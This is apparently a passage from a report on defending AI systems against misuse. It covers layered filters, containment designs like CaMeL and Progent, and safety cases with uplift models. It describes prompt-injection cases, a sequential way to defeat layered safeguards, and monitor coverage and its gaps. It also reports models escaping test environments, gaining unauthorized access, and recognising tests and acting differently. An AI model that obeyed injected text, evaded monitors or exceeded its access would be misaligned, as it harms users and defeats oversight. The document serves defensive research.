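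False alarms do less harm when the system responds with something milder than blocking. In Patil's simulations, four layers raised false alarms on 13.8% of harmless conversations, but only 2.9% counted as false positives when the system flagged doubtful cases instead of blocking them. Anthropic's fallback to an older model also makes false alarms less harmful, since the user still gets an answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of tasks in the firm's general index, mostly science questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to curb false positives. It kept the blocks on work such as virology and toxicology.

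### Making layers more nearly independent

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that the same attacks are hard for both filters. Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to components built by different methods. In the extended model, the rate at which both filters miss an attack is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss rates across attacks. This covariance is negative if attacks that are hard for one filter tend to be easy for the other.

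In the earlier example, suppose each filter still misses 91% of a hard kind of attack that makes up 10% of the total, but the hard kind is different for each filter. Together they miss 0.19% of attacks, less than the 1% that the product rule predicts. An attacker who picks the best kind gets through 0.9% of the time, down from 83% when the filters shared a hard kind. This benefit disappears if one message can combine both hard kinds, so a developer should test combinations of attacks that each beat a single layer.

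Yang's results suggest that a different mechanism helps more than a different supplier. Layers may also differ in what they examine. Anthropic's auto mode combines the probes, which read data coming into the model, with a classifier that checks the model's outgoing actions. An attack worded to evade the probes must still produce an action that the classifier allows. Anthropic says an attacker must defeat both "independently", but its published success rates cover the combination and do not show how often the two fail together.

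Layered defenses are weaker when an attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt. Suppose that two independent layers each let through 1% of attempts. If every blocked attempt looks the same, an attacker needs about 10,000 attempts on average. If the attacker can see which layer blocked an attempt, and can change one part of the attack without spoiling the rest, about 100 attempts may be enough to beat one layer and another 100 to beat the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence in this way. Giving the same refusal whichever layer blocks the attempt makes this harder, although response times and other clues may still reveal which layer it was.

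To find out whether layers have different weaknesses, a developer has to run the same attacks through all of them and count the attacks they miss together. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in the comparison. Four of their seven safeguards left at least 770 of 800 attack prompts untouched, so they seemed to share weaknesses when they were hardly doing anything. The developer also has to attack the assembled system, because tests of separate layers can't reveal a problem like the one with Fable 5.1's fallback. Layers that don't interpret the attacker's text, such as a fixed list of addresses to which an agent may send mail, are the least likely to share a language model's weaknesses.

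## Limiting damage with rules enforced outside the model

The safeguards covered so far are meant to lower the chance that a model does what an attacker wants. Containment assumes the attacker will sometimes succeed and uses ordinary code outside the model to limit what the model can then do. If an agent that summarizes mail has no tool for sending it, a hidden instruction to forward the inbox fails even when the model tries to obey.

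David C recommends this approach in the December 2025 guidance for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into misusing them, and David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. In the worst case, letting a model read hostile text is the same as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. Designers should therefore focus on deterministic limits on the model's actions, not just on keeping malicious text away from it. The guidance also includes a rule from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, the mail agent from the earlier example would lose the ability to send mail as soon as it opened a stranger's message.

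### Privileges, monitors and labels

Containment for agents borrows heavily from 1970s computer security, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) show in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege (1975), a program should have only the access its job requires. Anderson (1972) required a reference monitor to check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. A language model is too large to verify, so the newer designs put the monitor between the model and its tools.

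Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as a program combines or transforms the data. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label lists who could have written it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the rules for combining labels. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. If the same groups are instead listed as possible writers of the two documents, all four people could have influenced the text.

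Biba's integrity model, published in 1977, uses such labels to restrict what a program can do. A program that reads untrusted data drops to a lower integrity level and can no longer authorize actions that require a higher one. Applied strictly, this rule would stop an agent from doing anything important once it had read an email from a stranger. Several newer designs avoid the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the part of the agent that chooses actions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) traces this idea to operating systems in which a privileged process does the sensitive work and unprivileged processes can reach it only through a narrow interface.

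### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides an agent's work between two language models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a short Python program that would complete the task. It sees no emails, web pages or other outside data.
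2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the results of tool calls in variables whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. If the task requires understanding untrusted text, the program sends that text to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and keeps track of which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels on the arguments against a security policy and refuses any call that breaks it.

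In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. A malicious email in the mailbox tells the agent to send the top message to an attacker. An ordinary agent reads that email alongside the user's request and may obey it. In CaMeL, the program already contains its three steps: fetch the emails, have the quarantined model summarize them, and send the result to the manager. If the malicious email fools the quarantined model, that model can only return a bad summary. The program has no step that sends mail to the attacker, and the planning model never sees the malicious instruction.

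The policy check matters when untrusted data ends up in a sensitive argument. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to an address given in one of the emails, whoever wrote that email could choose the recipient without changing the program. The label would show where the address came from, and the policy could forbid sending private data to it.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67%, so CaMeL may reduce task completion by more than the first comparison suggests.

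Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated that their own system, CaMeL, can still leak information through side channels. Tallam and Miller describe a program that reads a secret number and fetches a public page that many times. Each fetch contains only harmless data, but anyone who counts the fetches learns the number.

### FIDES and Progent

FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model see trusted data and hides a tool result in a variable only if showing the result would lower the trust level of the conversation. One of its policies allows a consequential action only when no untrusted data influenced the choice to take it. Another allows data to go only to people with permission to read it.

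For some tasks, the planner needs information from untrusted text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can have a quarantined model read the text and answer only yes or no. An attacker may cause the wrong answer, but cannot fit a new instruction into one bit. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants. The planner passes them to the calendar tool without reading them, though the attacker could still create a false appointment.

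On AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and none with them on. They left out the restricted answers because few of the tasks needed them. FIDES completed fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Without an attack, it averaged 50% across the four groups of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. An ordinary agent under the same kind of policy completed only 42%, because reading almost anything untrusted blocked its later actions. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over that agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

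*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against rules about tools and their arguments, without changing the agent's design. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that settles certain logical questions exactly, then determines whether a change would permit any new call. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while those that add permissions need approval.

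In one Progent example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice sent by email. The list asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack, and one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The current rules allow the agent to read mail and post to the user's own Slack account, but not to send email. Progent therefore blocks the forwarding call, and the agent still posts the summary. If the malicious email also misleads the model that writes the rules, that model's request for a new permission still needs approval.

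On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark for agents, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. (These figures differ slightly from the ones Christodorescu and colleagues quote.) The simulated user approved every request for new permissions, so the code was enforcing rules that a language model had written, and those rules could be wrong. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion of permissions, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, which suggests that review need not take much of the user's time.

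### When one agent instructs another

A group of agents can be insecure even if every member is secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent put the summary in its request to the third agent, which handled notifications. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

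Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. They set no security policies, so the test covered only attacks that change an agent's plan. On a separate set of professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by about 25 percentage points on average, but by 14 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

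Meta's Rule of Two advises against giving an agent untrusted input, private data and the power to act all at once. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) tested a team of five agents that pays a company's suppliers. Each agent followed the rule, but text from an email could pass between them until it reached one that had private data and could change bank details. In 7 of 40 runs, a malicious email caused the team to change a supplier's account. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read email with an ordinary program that extracts four fields from each invoice, and the attack failed in all 40 runs.

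### Testing containment against adaptive attackers

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested these systems mainly on static attacks. Static tests also made 12 defenses look strong before Nasr and colleagues broke them. Narisetty and colleagues therefore ran an adaptive test of Progent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, acted as the agent and also wrote Progent's rules. They ran the test three times, pairing eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications with every attack goal for the same application.

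The adaptive attack targeted the model that writes the rules. It tried to get the model to add a permission for the malicious action by presenting the action as a routine step that the user had already authorized.

| Application | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
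| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average task completion under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the attack's softer wording made the agent less likely to obey, and that this outweighed any gain in fooling the rule writer. They did not try optimized attacks or attacks that use only permitted tools. In their own adaptive tests with GPT-4o, Shi and colleagues had found that attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

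Alhindi gave the attacker full control of the agent by replacing the model with a script that made every call the attacker's goal required, so the results did not depend on how persuasive an attack was. The agent ran on seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines that researchers have proved correct for certain configurations, though not the one in this test. With all functions available, the script succeeded in 248 of 249 AgentDojo cases. When the kernel allowed only the functions each task needed, it stopped 181 of those 248 attacks, or 73%.

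This result depends much less on the attacker's skill than an ordinary attack success rate does. A better-worded injection cannot give an attacker more control than the script already had, and repeating a forbidden call doesn't help. An attacker could do better only by reaching the same goal with permitted functions. In a separate test with ordinary injections and GPT-4o-mini, the limits cut the attack success rate from 48% to 7%.

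The 73% is probably optimistic for a real deployment, because Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's own solution. A designer who doesn't know the task in advance would have to grant more permissions. The enforcement code can also have bugs. Alhindi cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the proxy that was its only way out.

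### What the rules leave open

Someone has to write the policy, and an agent's policy may need to change with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps, whose developers can choose permissions for a fixed purpose. An agent asked to comment on an issue in GitLab, a tool for managing software projects, needs permission to write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose that permission, but by then it has read untrusted text that could influence the new policy. Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL needs a policy function for each tool, and that these functions could become hard to maintain in a company with hundreds of tools.

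Careful rules can work well on a known set of tasks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compares its own system with Progent, which used hand-written policies, and reports no successful attacks against either. But a strict policy can also stop legitimate work. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a list of approved payees reduced task completion from 100% to 80% in tests without an attack, because it blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee.

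The labels must also be correct. Most systems label the user's request as trusted, but a user may paste in text from a malicious web page, and every later check would then rely on a false label.

An attacker can also misuse actions that the policy permits. Every attack that succeeded against Alhindi's limits used only functions the task needed. About half of the successful ordinary injections used the payment function to send money to the attacker. Checking where the payee's details came from would stop some of these attacks, but it would not help if the user had asked the agent to pay an emailed invoice, because the correct details would come from the same untrusted source.

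Attackers may be able to exploit even a fixed plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes branch steering, in which a fake button or other visual trick gets an agent to take a harmful branch already in its plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a defense that limits the damage by fixing in advance which websites and tool settings each branch may use.

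Open-ended tasks are especially difficult because the agent can't plan them fully before it reads outside data. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require it, and included helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in. CaMeL and other defenses that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on these tasks. Progent also did much worse, because accurate rules are harder to write for a larger set of tools.

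Undefended agents are also most vulnerable on these tasks. In banking tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, but 13.9% when the user fully specified the request.

Limits on tools don't prevent harmful text. A malicious document can make a model write a misleading summary, or one that repeats the attacker's instruction to a person who then follows it. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude such attacks from CaMeL's goals, and Shi and colleagues do the same for Progent. Tool limits also don't stop many jailbreaks. If a user persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, the answer itself is harmful, and there is no tool call to block. For these cases, developers have to rely on refusal training and classifiers, whose failure rates are uncertain.

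### Do only deterministic boundaries count?

Some researchers think that only deterministic boundaries provide real security against prompt injection. Narisetty and colleagues point out that parameterized queries stopped SQL injection without recognizing malicious input. They argue that a defense whose chance of failure keeps rising with repeated attempts "reduces incidents; it does not bound them". Costa and colleagues consider deterministic guarantees necessary for critical uses such as banking and medicine.

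Critics of strict boundaries argue that they have too many drawbacks and that a well-trained model with layered filters can be good enough for many uses. Some recent results support this view. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 without CaMeL resisted all 949 attacks, and Fable 5 resisted 98.5%. In *aiAuthZ*, two models with no defense each resisted every attack in 20 cases. For at least one of them, the list of approved payees therefore brought no measured security benefit and still blocked legitimate work.

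*INFUSE* (2026) tested simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent on agents that run shell commands. Neither clearly reduced the attack success rate, whereas a defense within the model did. This result applies only to the simplified versions, and rules are hard to enforce on a command line because a single command can do many things.

These favorable results for hardened models come mostly from tests with fixed attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since large-scale adaptive testing has produced successful attacks against every leading model it covered. Claude Opus 5 did well against one automated attacker, but a newer one succeeded on more than 90% of attempts. A company that relies on the model alone is therefore assuming that no such attacker will target its product, or that it could absorb the loss.

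That may be reasonable for an agent that drafts replies for a person to check, but not for one that can empty a bank account. Even for the second agent, a company needs both kinds of defense. Code can cap the size of a payment however often an attacker tries, but the model and its filters have to catch fraudulent payments below the cap. Shi and colleagues found that the approaches combine well. Adding Progent to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 cut the success rate of attacks from 6.8% to 0.5%. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

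## Building an assurance argument

After testing a system's safeguards and limiting what the system can do, a developer still has to decide whether to release it. In fields such as nuclear power, engineers support such decisions with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. They call it a safety case when the claim concerns harm.

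An assurance case has a top claim, evidence such as test results, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claim. For the first section's server, which checks signed messages, the top claim might be that the server never acts on a forged message. The evidence could be a review of the short checking routine. The argument would be that every message goes through the routine and that nobody without the key can produce a valid signature. The claim would be false if the server acted on even one forged message.

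If attackers sometimes jailbreak a model, its developer can still claim that expected harm will stay below some level *T*, for a stated kind of attacker and a stated period (the next section covers how to choose *T*). A single successful attack doesn't refute this claim, because the developer expected some attacks to succeed. But the claim can become false without any change to the system if attackers improve.

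### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, works through such an argument for an AI assistant that could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. It follows five steps from the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation* (February 2025). The developer states which attackers and harms the safeguards must handle, describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and explains why this is enough.

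The attacker in the example is a novice with less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of such an attempt, and a red team tries to get the assistant to fulfill them, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). Each red teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. The developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate how long real attackers would need.

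Clymer and colleagues evaluate account bans separately, because red teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The main red team keeps its accounts, but the developer tells the red teamers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their scores. A second team measures how long the penalty should be by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks. Experts then adjust the penalty to account for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

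The curves show how much effort an attacker needs, but not whether attackers would make that effort. For that, Clymer and colleagues use an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. Experts supply most of its inputs:

- *a* is the number of attempts per year.
- *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- *f*(*t*) is the willingness-to-pay distribution, which describes how much time attackers will spend before they give up.
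- *p*(*t*) is the time-cost curve, the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time *t* on it.

The expected harm per year is then

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates this with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one. The uplift is the harm with the protected assistant minus the harm with no assistant. Only the time-cost curve changes between the three cases. Suppose an attacker makes *Q* requests per day to an unprotected assistant, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days, and that evading the safeguards for all of them takes another *E*(*r*) days. The protected curve follows from the unprotected one:

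*p*<sub>protected</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unprotected</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

In this model, attackers get the same help as before but have to wait longer for it, and some of them give up first.

### A small example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 novices a year try to write a destructive computer virus, and each success causes $50 million in damage. With an unprotected assistant, a novice makes one useful request per day. The red team needs another day and a half to get each answer past the safeguards. It would also lose an account every ten requests, and each replacement takes five days, which adds half a day per request. Each answer therefore takes three days instead of one, so a novice would get as much done in nine months with the protected assistant as in three months with the unprotected one. These figures and those in the table are invented.

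| Time the novice will spend | Share of novices | Success with no assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25% | 0.4% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 9 months | 5% | 2% | 12% | 3% |
| Average | | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.275% |
| Expected damage per year | | $10 million | $85 million | $13.75 million |

The unprotected assistant adds $75 million a year to the expected damage, and the protected one adds $3.75 million. If *T* is $5 million, the developer can release the protected assistant.

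The result is sensitive to how evasion times vary between attackers. Suppose one novice in ten has a universal jailbreak and spends no time on evasion, while the others still need two extra days per request. The average evasion time falls only from 2 days to 1.8, but the uplift nearly triples, to $10.9 million. A developer should therefore model the whole distribution of evasion times, not just the average, as Clymer and colleagues do by treating *E*(*r*) as a random quantity.

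The same formula covers measures outside the assistant. If hospitals and power companies fix the flaws that viruses exploit, *D* or the chance of success falls, and so does the uplift.

### The tree of claims

Clymer and colleagues arrange the safety case as a tree in which lower claims support higher ones. The uplift estimate supports only one branch.

| Claim | Content | Main support |
|---|---|---|
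| C0 | The assistant does not raise the risk of a class of harms above *T* | C1, C2 and C3 |
| C1 | It could do so only by helping novices along one particular route | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| C2 | Risk along that route stays below *T* while the safeguards and policies are in force | C2.1, C2.2 and C2.3 |
| C2.1 | The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Written policies |
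| C2.2 | The evaluations are more likely to overestimate than underestimate risk over the next month | The red team's skill and pay, the ban evaluation and expert review |
| C2.3 | The current estimate is below *T* | The uplift model |
| C3 | The safeguards will stay in place | Written policies, and a lack of outsiders able to remove them |

Red-team results are mainly evidence about C2.2 and C2.3, but any of the other claims could be false. For example, if the assistant helps attackers along a route the experts overlooked, C1 is false and the uplift estimate covers the wrong threat.

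Anthropic's experience suggests that C3 needs careful checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later had a model scan the transcripts, and staff who read the most worrying ones found no clearly concerning misuse. The evidence for C3 in the example would not have revealed this gap, because nobody outside the company removed anything. Stronger evidence would be an automatic check that sends a known forbidden request through every route to the model each day and confirms that the classifier blocks it.

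### Why the argument expires

The red team may have dozens of members, while a released assistant may have millions of users, any of whom can find a jailbreak and publish it. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team continue after release, watching social media and black markets for new methods. The developer buys any jailbreak that costs less than a novice might pay, and outsiders can earn a bounty for reporting others. The developer adds reported jailbreaks to the training data and updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours.

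Daily patching makes the evaluation harder to run fairly. A red teamer with a universal jailbreak could work through the whole set of requests before the next patch, whereas a novice could use only a few answers a day. In the example, the developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

C2.1 allows a month to correct a dangerous deployment, by improving the safeguards or restricting access. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary and test it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. Risk rises gradually, because novices still need time to finish their attempts. With the simulation's illustrative inputs, risk takes three months to exceed *T*, so a correction within a month is fast enough.

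It would be too slow for an attack that takes days. In the invented example, if expected damage jumped to the unprotected level at once, one month would add about $6 million, which is more than *T*, the limit for the whole year. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

A safety case should have an expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner, such as a new model version, a published universal jailbreak or a change to the fallback model. Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026) in February and expects to issue a new one every three to six months. That may be too slow for this field. The August edition covers the period to July 15, so it does not cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released soon after that date.

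### What failure-free testing can support

Software engineers encountered the limits of testing long before language models. Aviation regulators want critical systems to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that nobody can demonstrate such a rate by testing. By the rule of three, the test would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once. Combining several separately written versions doesn't solve the problem, because feasible tests can't show that the versions fail independently.

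In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini worked out what a run without failures says about the future. If an assessor starts with almost no idea of the failure rate and the system runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *s* hours is about

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

A system that has survived 1,000 hours therefore has about an even chance of surviving 1,000 more. Anthropic's public bounty on Claude Opus 4.8 produced no universal jailbreak in roughly 1,000 hours. If 2,000 people each spent half an hour a day attacking a released model, they would match that effort on the first day. By this formula, the safeguards would have about a 3% chance of lasting 30 days.

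Assessors can claim more if they have other reasons to trust a system, such as a careful design process. A standard Bayesian calculation requires them to express that trust as a full probability distribution, which they can rarely do. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood and others developed later, requires only a partial belief and uses the worst distribution consistent with it.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a filter fails on at most one request in 10,000. In the worst case, the other 10% is the chance that the filter always fails, which makes the expected failure rate just over 10% before any tests. If the filter then passes 1,000 tests, very high failure rates are no longer plausible, and the worst-case expected rate drops to about 1.4 in 10,000. If the assessor had initially been only 50% sure, it would be 3.8 in 10,000, so the result still depends on the initial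 belief even after the tests. For conventional software, that belief might rest on a proof that covers most of the code. It is hard to see what would justify such a belief about a model's refusals.

All of these methods assume that test conditions resemble operating conditions. Engineers who test flight software can record real flights and reproduce the same mix of conditions. But attackers choose their inputs after studying the defense, and they repeat whatever works. A flight computer that fails once in a million hours will probably not fail again in the next hour, whereas a published jailbreak can raise the failure rate from nearly zero to nearly one overnight.

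*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) states the requirement formally for a checker that makes many decisions. If the chance of a mistake on decision *i* is at most α<sub>*i*</sub>, whatever happened earlier, the chance of any mistake is at most the sum of the α<sub>*i*</sub>. It is hard to show that each limit holds whatever happened earlier, and a low error rate on a fixed test set does not establish it. The paper treats a bound without better support as "a specification target rather than a measured guarantee". A developer who needs a very low figure should get it from containment rather than from attack tests.

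### Where the example is weakest

C2.2 requires red teamers who are, on average, more skilled than the novices they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues would hire them for their record of evading safeguards, pay bonuses for success and exclude anyone with shares in the company. A team that meets this requirement can still miss a jailbreak that very few novices would find. If one novice in 1,000 would find a universal jailbreak, a team of 20 people with the same odds would have a 98% chance of finding none, while 10,000 novices would find about ten. Greater skill improves the team's odds, but it may not make up for such a large difference in numbers. The search for published jailbreaks can catch some of what the team misses, but only after someone has found and shared it.

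The expert-judged inputs are probably weaker still. Catastrophic attempts are rare and secret, so experts have little data on how many people make them or how long they persist. The model also assumes that the assistant doesn't change the number of attempts, but a helpful assistant might encourage more people to try. If it raised the number in the invented example from 100 to 150, expected damage with the protected assistant would be $20.6 million, and the uplift would be $10.6 million instead of $3.75 million. A cautious expert might use 150 both with and without the assistant, but this gives an uplift of only $5.6 million because it also raises the estimated damage without the assistant.

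Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and recommend cautious values. But cautious values can inflate the estimate, because the errors multiply. If experts double each of four inputs that the model multiplies together, the estimate comes out 16 times higher. Developers may then stop taking the warnings seriously.

The evaluation must also show how the model will behave after release. In the example, Clymer and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to have hidden goals that involve helping novices cause harm, and that models could not fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety testing. The second argument has become harder to make. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers examined the internal workings of Anthropic's Mythos model and found that it recognized tests and adjusted its behavior without any sign of this in its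 written reasoning. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher recounts an experiment that removed training examples in which a model mentioned being tested, but such mentions still became more common as training went on.

Test awareness could bias a red-team result in either direction. A model might refuse more often, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes the opposite effect, in which models comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. For misuse safeguards, a developer can reduce the problem by having red teamers attack the live service, where their requests look much like those of real attackers. The problem is more serious for claims about what a model would do unprompted, because testing those claims requires simulating situations that rarely occur.

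### Do the numbers hide judgment?

Most of what goes into a figure such as $3.75 million is opinion rather than measurement. A developer who wants to release a product can adjust the least certain inputs until the total falls below *T*, and an outsider would have trouble proving any of them wrong. Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs.

They reply that an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none. People who decide without a model still make assumptions about how many attackers there are and how persistent they are, but nobody else can see or challenge those assumptions. In the invented example, anyone can work out that the case fails if there are more than 133 attempts a year, or if a successful one costs more than $67 million. An expert who believes there are 300 attempts a year knows to dispute the model's estimate of that number.

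The reply is convincing only if the developer publishes the inputs and shows how changing them affects the answer. A single total with no ranges would deserve the criticism. Choosing *T* and the method before seeing the results also helps, because either is easy to adjust afterward.

### Ratings in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's published reports have the structure of a safety case, but they mostly state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work or otherwise act against the developer's interests. It rated that risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating. In April 2026, the company rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models" and admitted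 to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low". The Next Web attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic raised the rating to allow for uncertainty, though The Next Web notes that the company thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower one. In November the rating for Claude Mythos 5.2 was still "low", and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

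A company can overlook evidence in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. It missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for an outside reviewer. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts then found no other cases as serious.

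*making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* explains how the August report breaks down the risk. For each of three kinds of misalignment (known, unknown but widespread, and unknown but limited to certain contexts), expected harm is the product of three factors: the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm nobody would prevent. The model resembles the uplift model, but its factors have ratings such as "low" and "somewhat low" instead of numbers.

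Verbal ratings such as "low" are too imprecise to multiply. If "low" could mean anything from 1% to 10%, the product of two low factors could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold range. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definition, and would lean toward "medium" for the August report.

Several of the ratings also depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to secretly evade oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Anthropic also claims that it would be somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown, widespread misalignment. Mowshowitz makes the related objection that if testing has missed the problem, monitoring may well miss it too. Arguments can therefore have common-cause failures, just as layers of safeguards can.

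Many of the supporting facts do have numbers.

| Subject | How Anthropic states it |
|---|---|
| Success of prompt injections in a given test | A percentage, with the number of attempts |
| Internal traffic that automated monitors read | Percentages for each type of traffic |
| Speed-up of AI research that serves as an early warning | A doubling of the earlier pace |
| Chance of preventing catastrophic harm from known misalignment | "Likely" |
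| Overall risk from misalignment | "Low" |

Anthropic could quantify more of the argument. It argues that a model would need many harmful actions to cause a catastrophe, and that monitors would likely catch at least one. According to Mowshowitz, one monitor reads a 25% sample of potentially impactful actions by the most common coding agents. Suppose only this monitor could catch a model's harmful actions, and it flagged half of those it read. If the outcomes were independent, five harmful actions would all escape notice about 51% of the time, and 20 would do so about 7% of the time. The real system has other monitors, but it also has a second stage that filters out false alarms. In two of Anthropic's tests, that stage also discarded most of the true alarms. An estimate that included all of this would be rough, but readers could see whether "likely" meant 60% or 99%.

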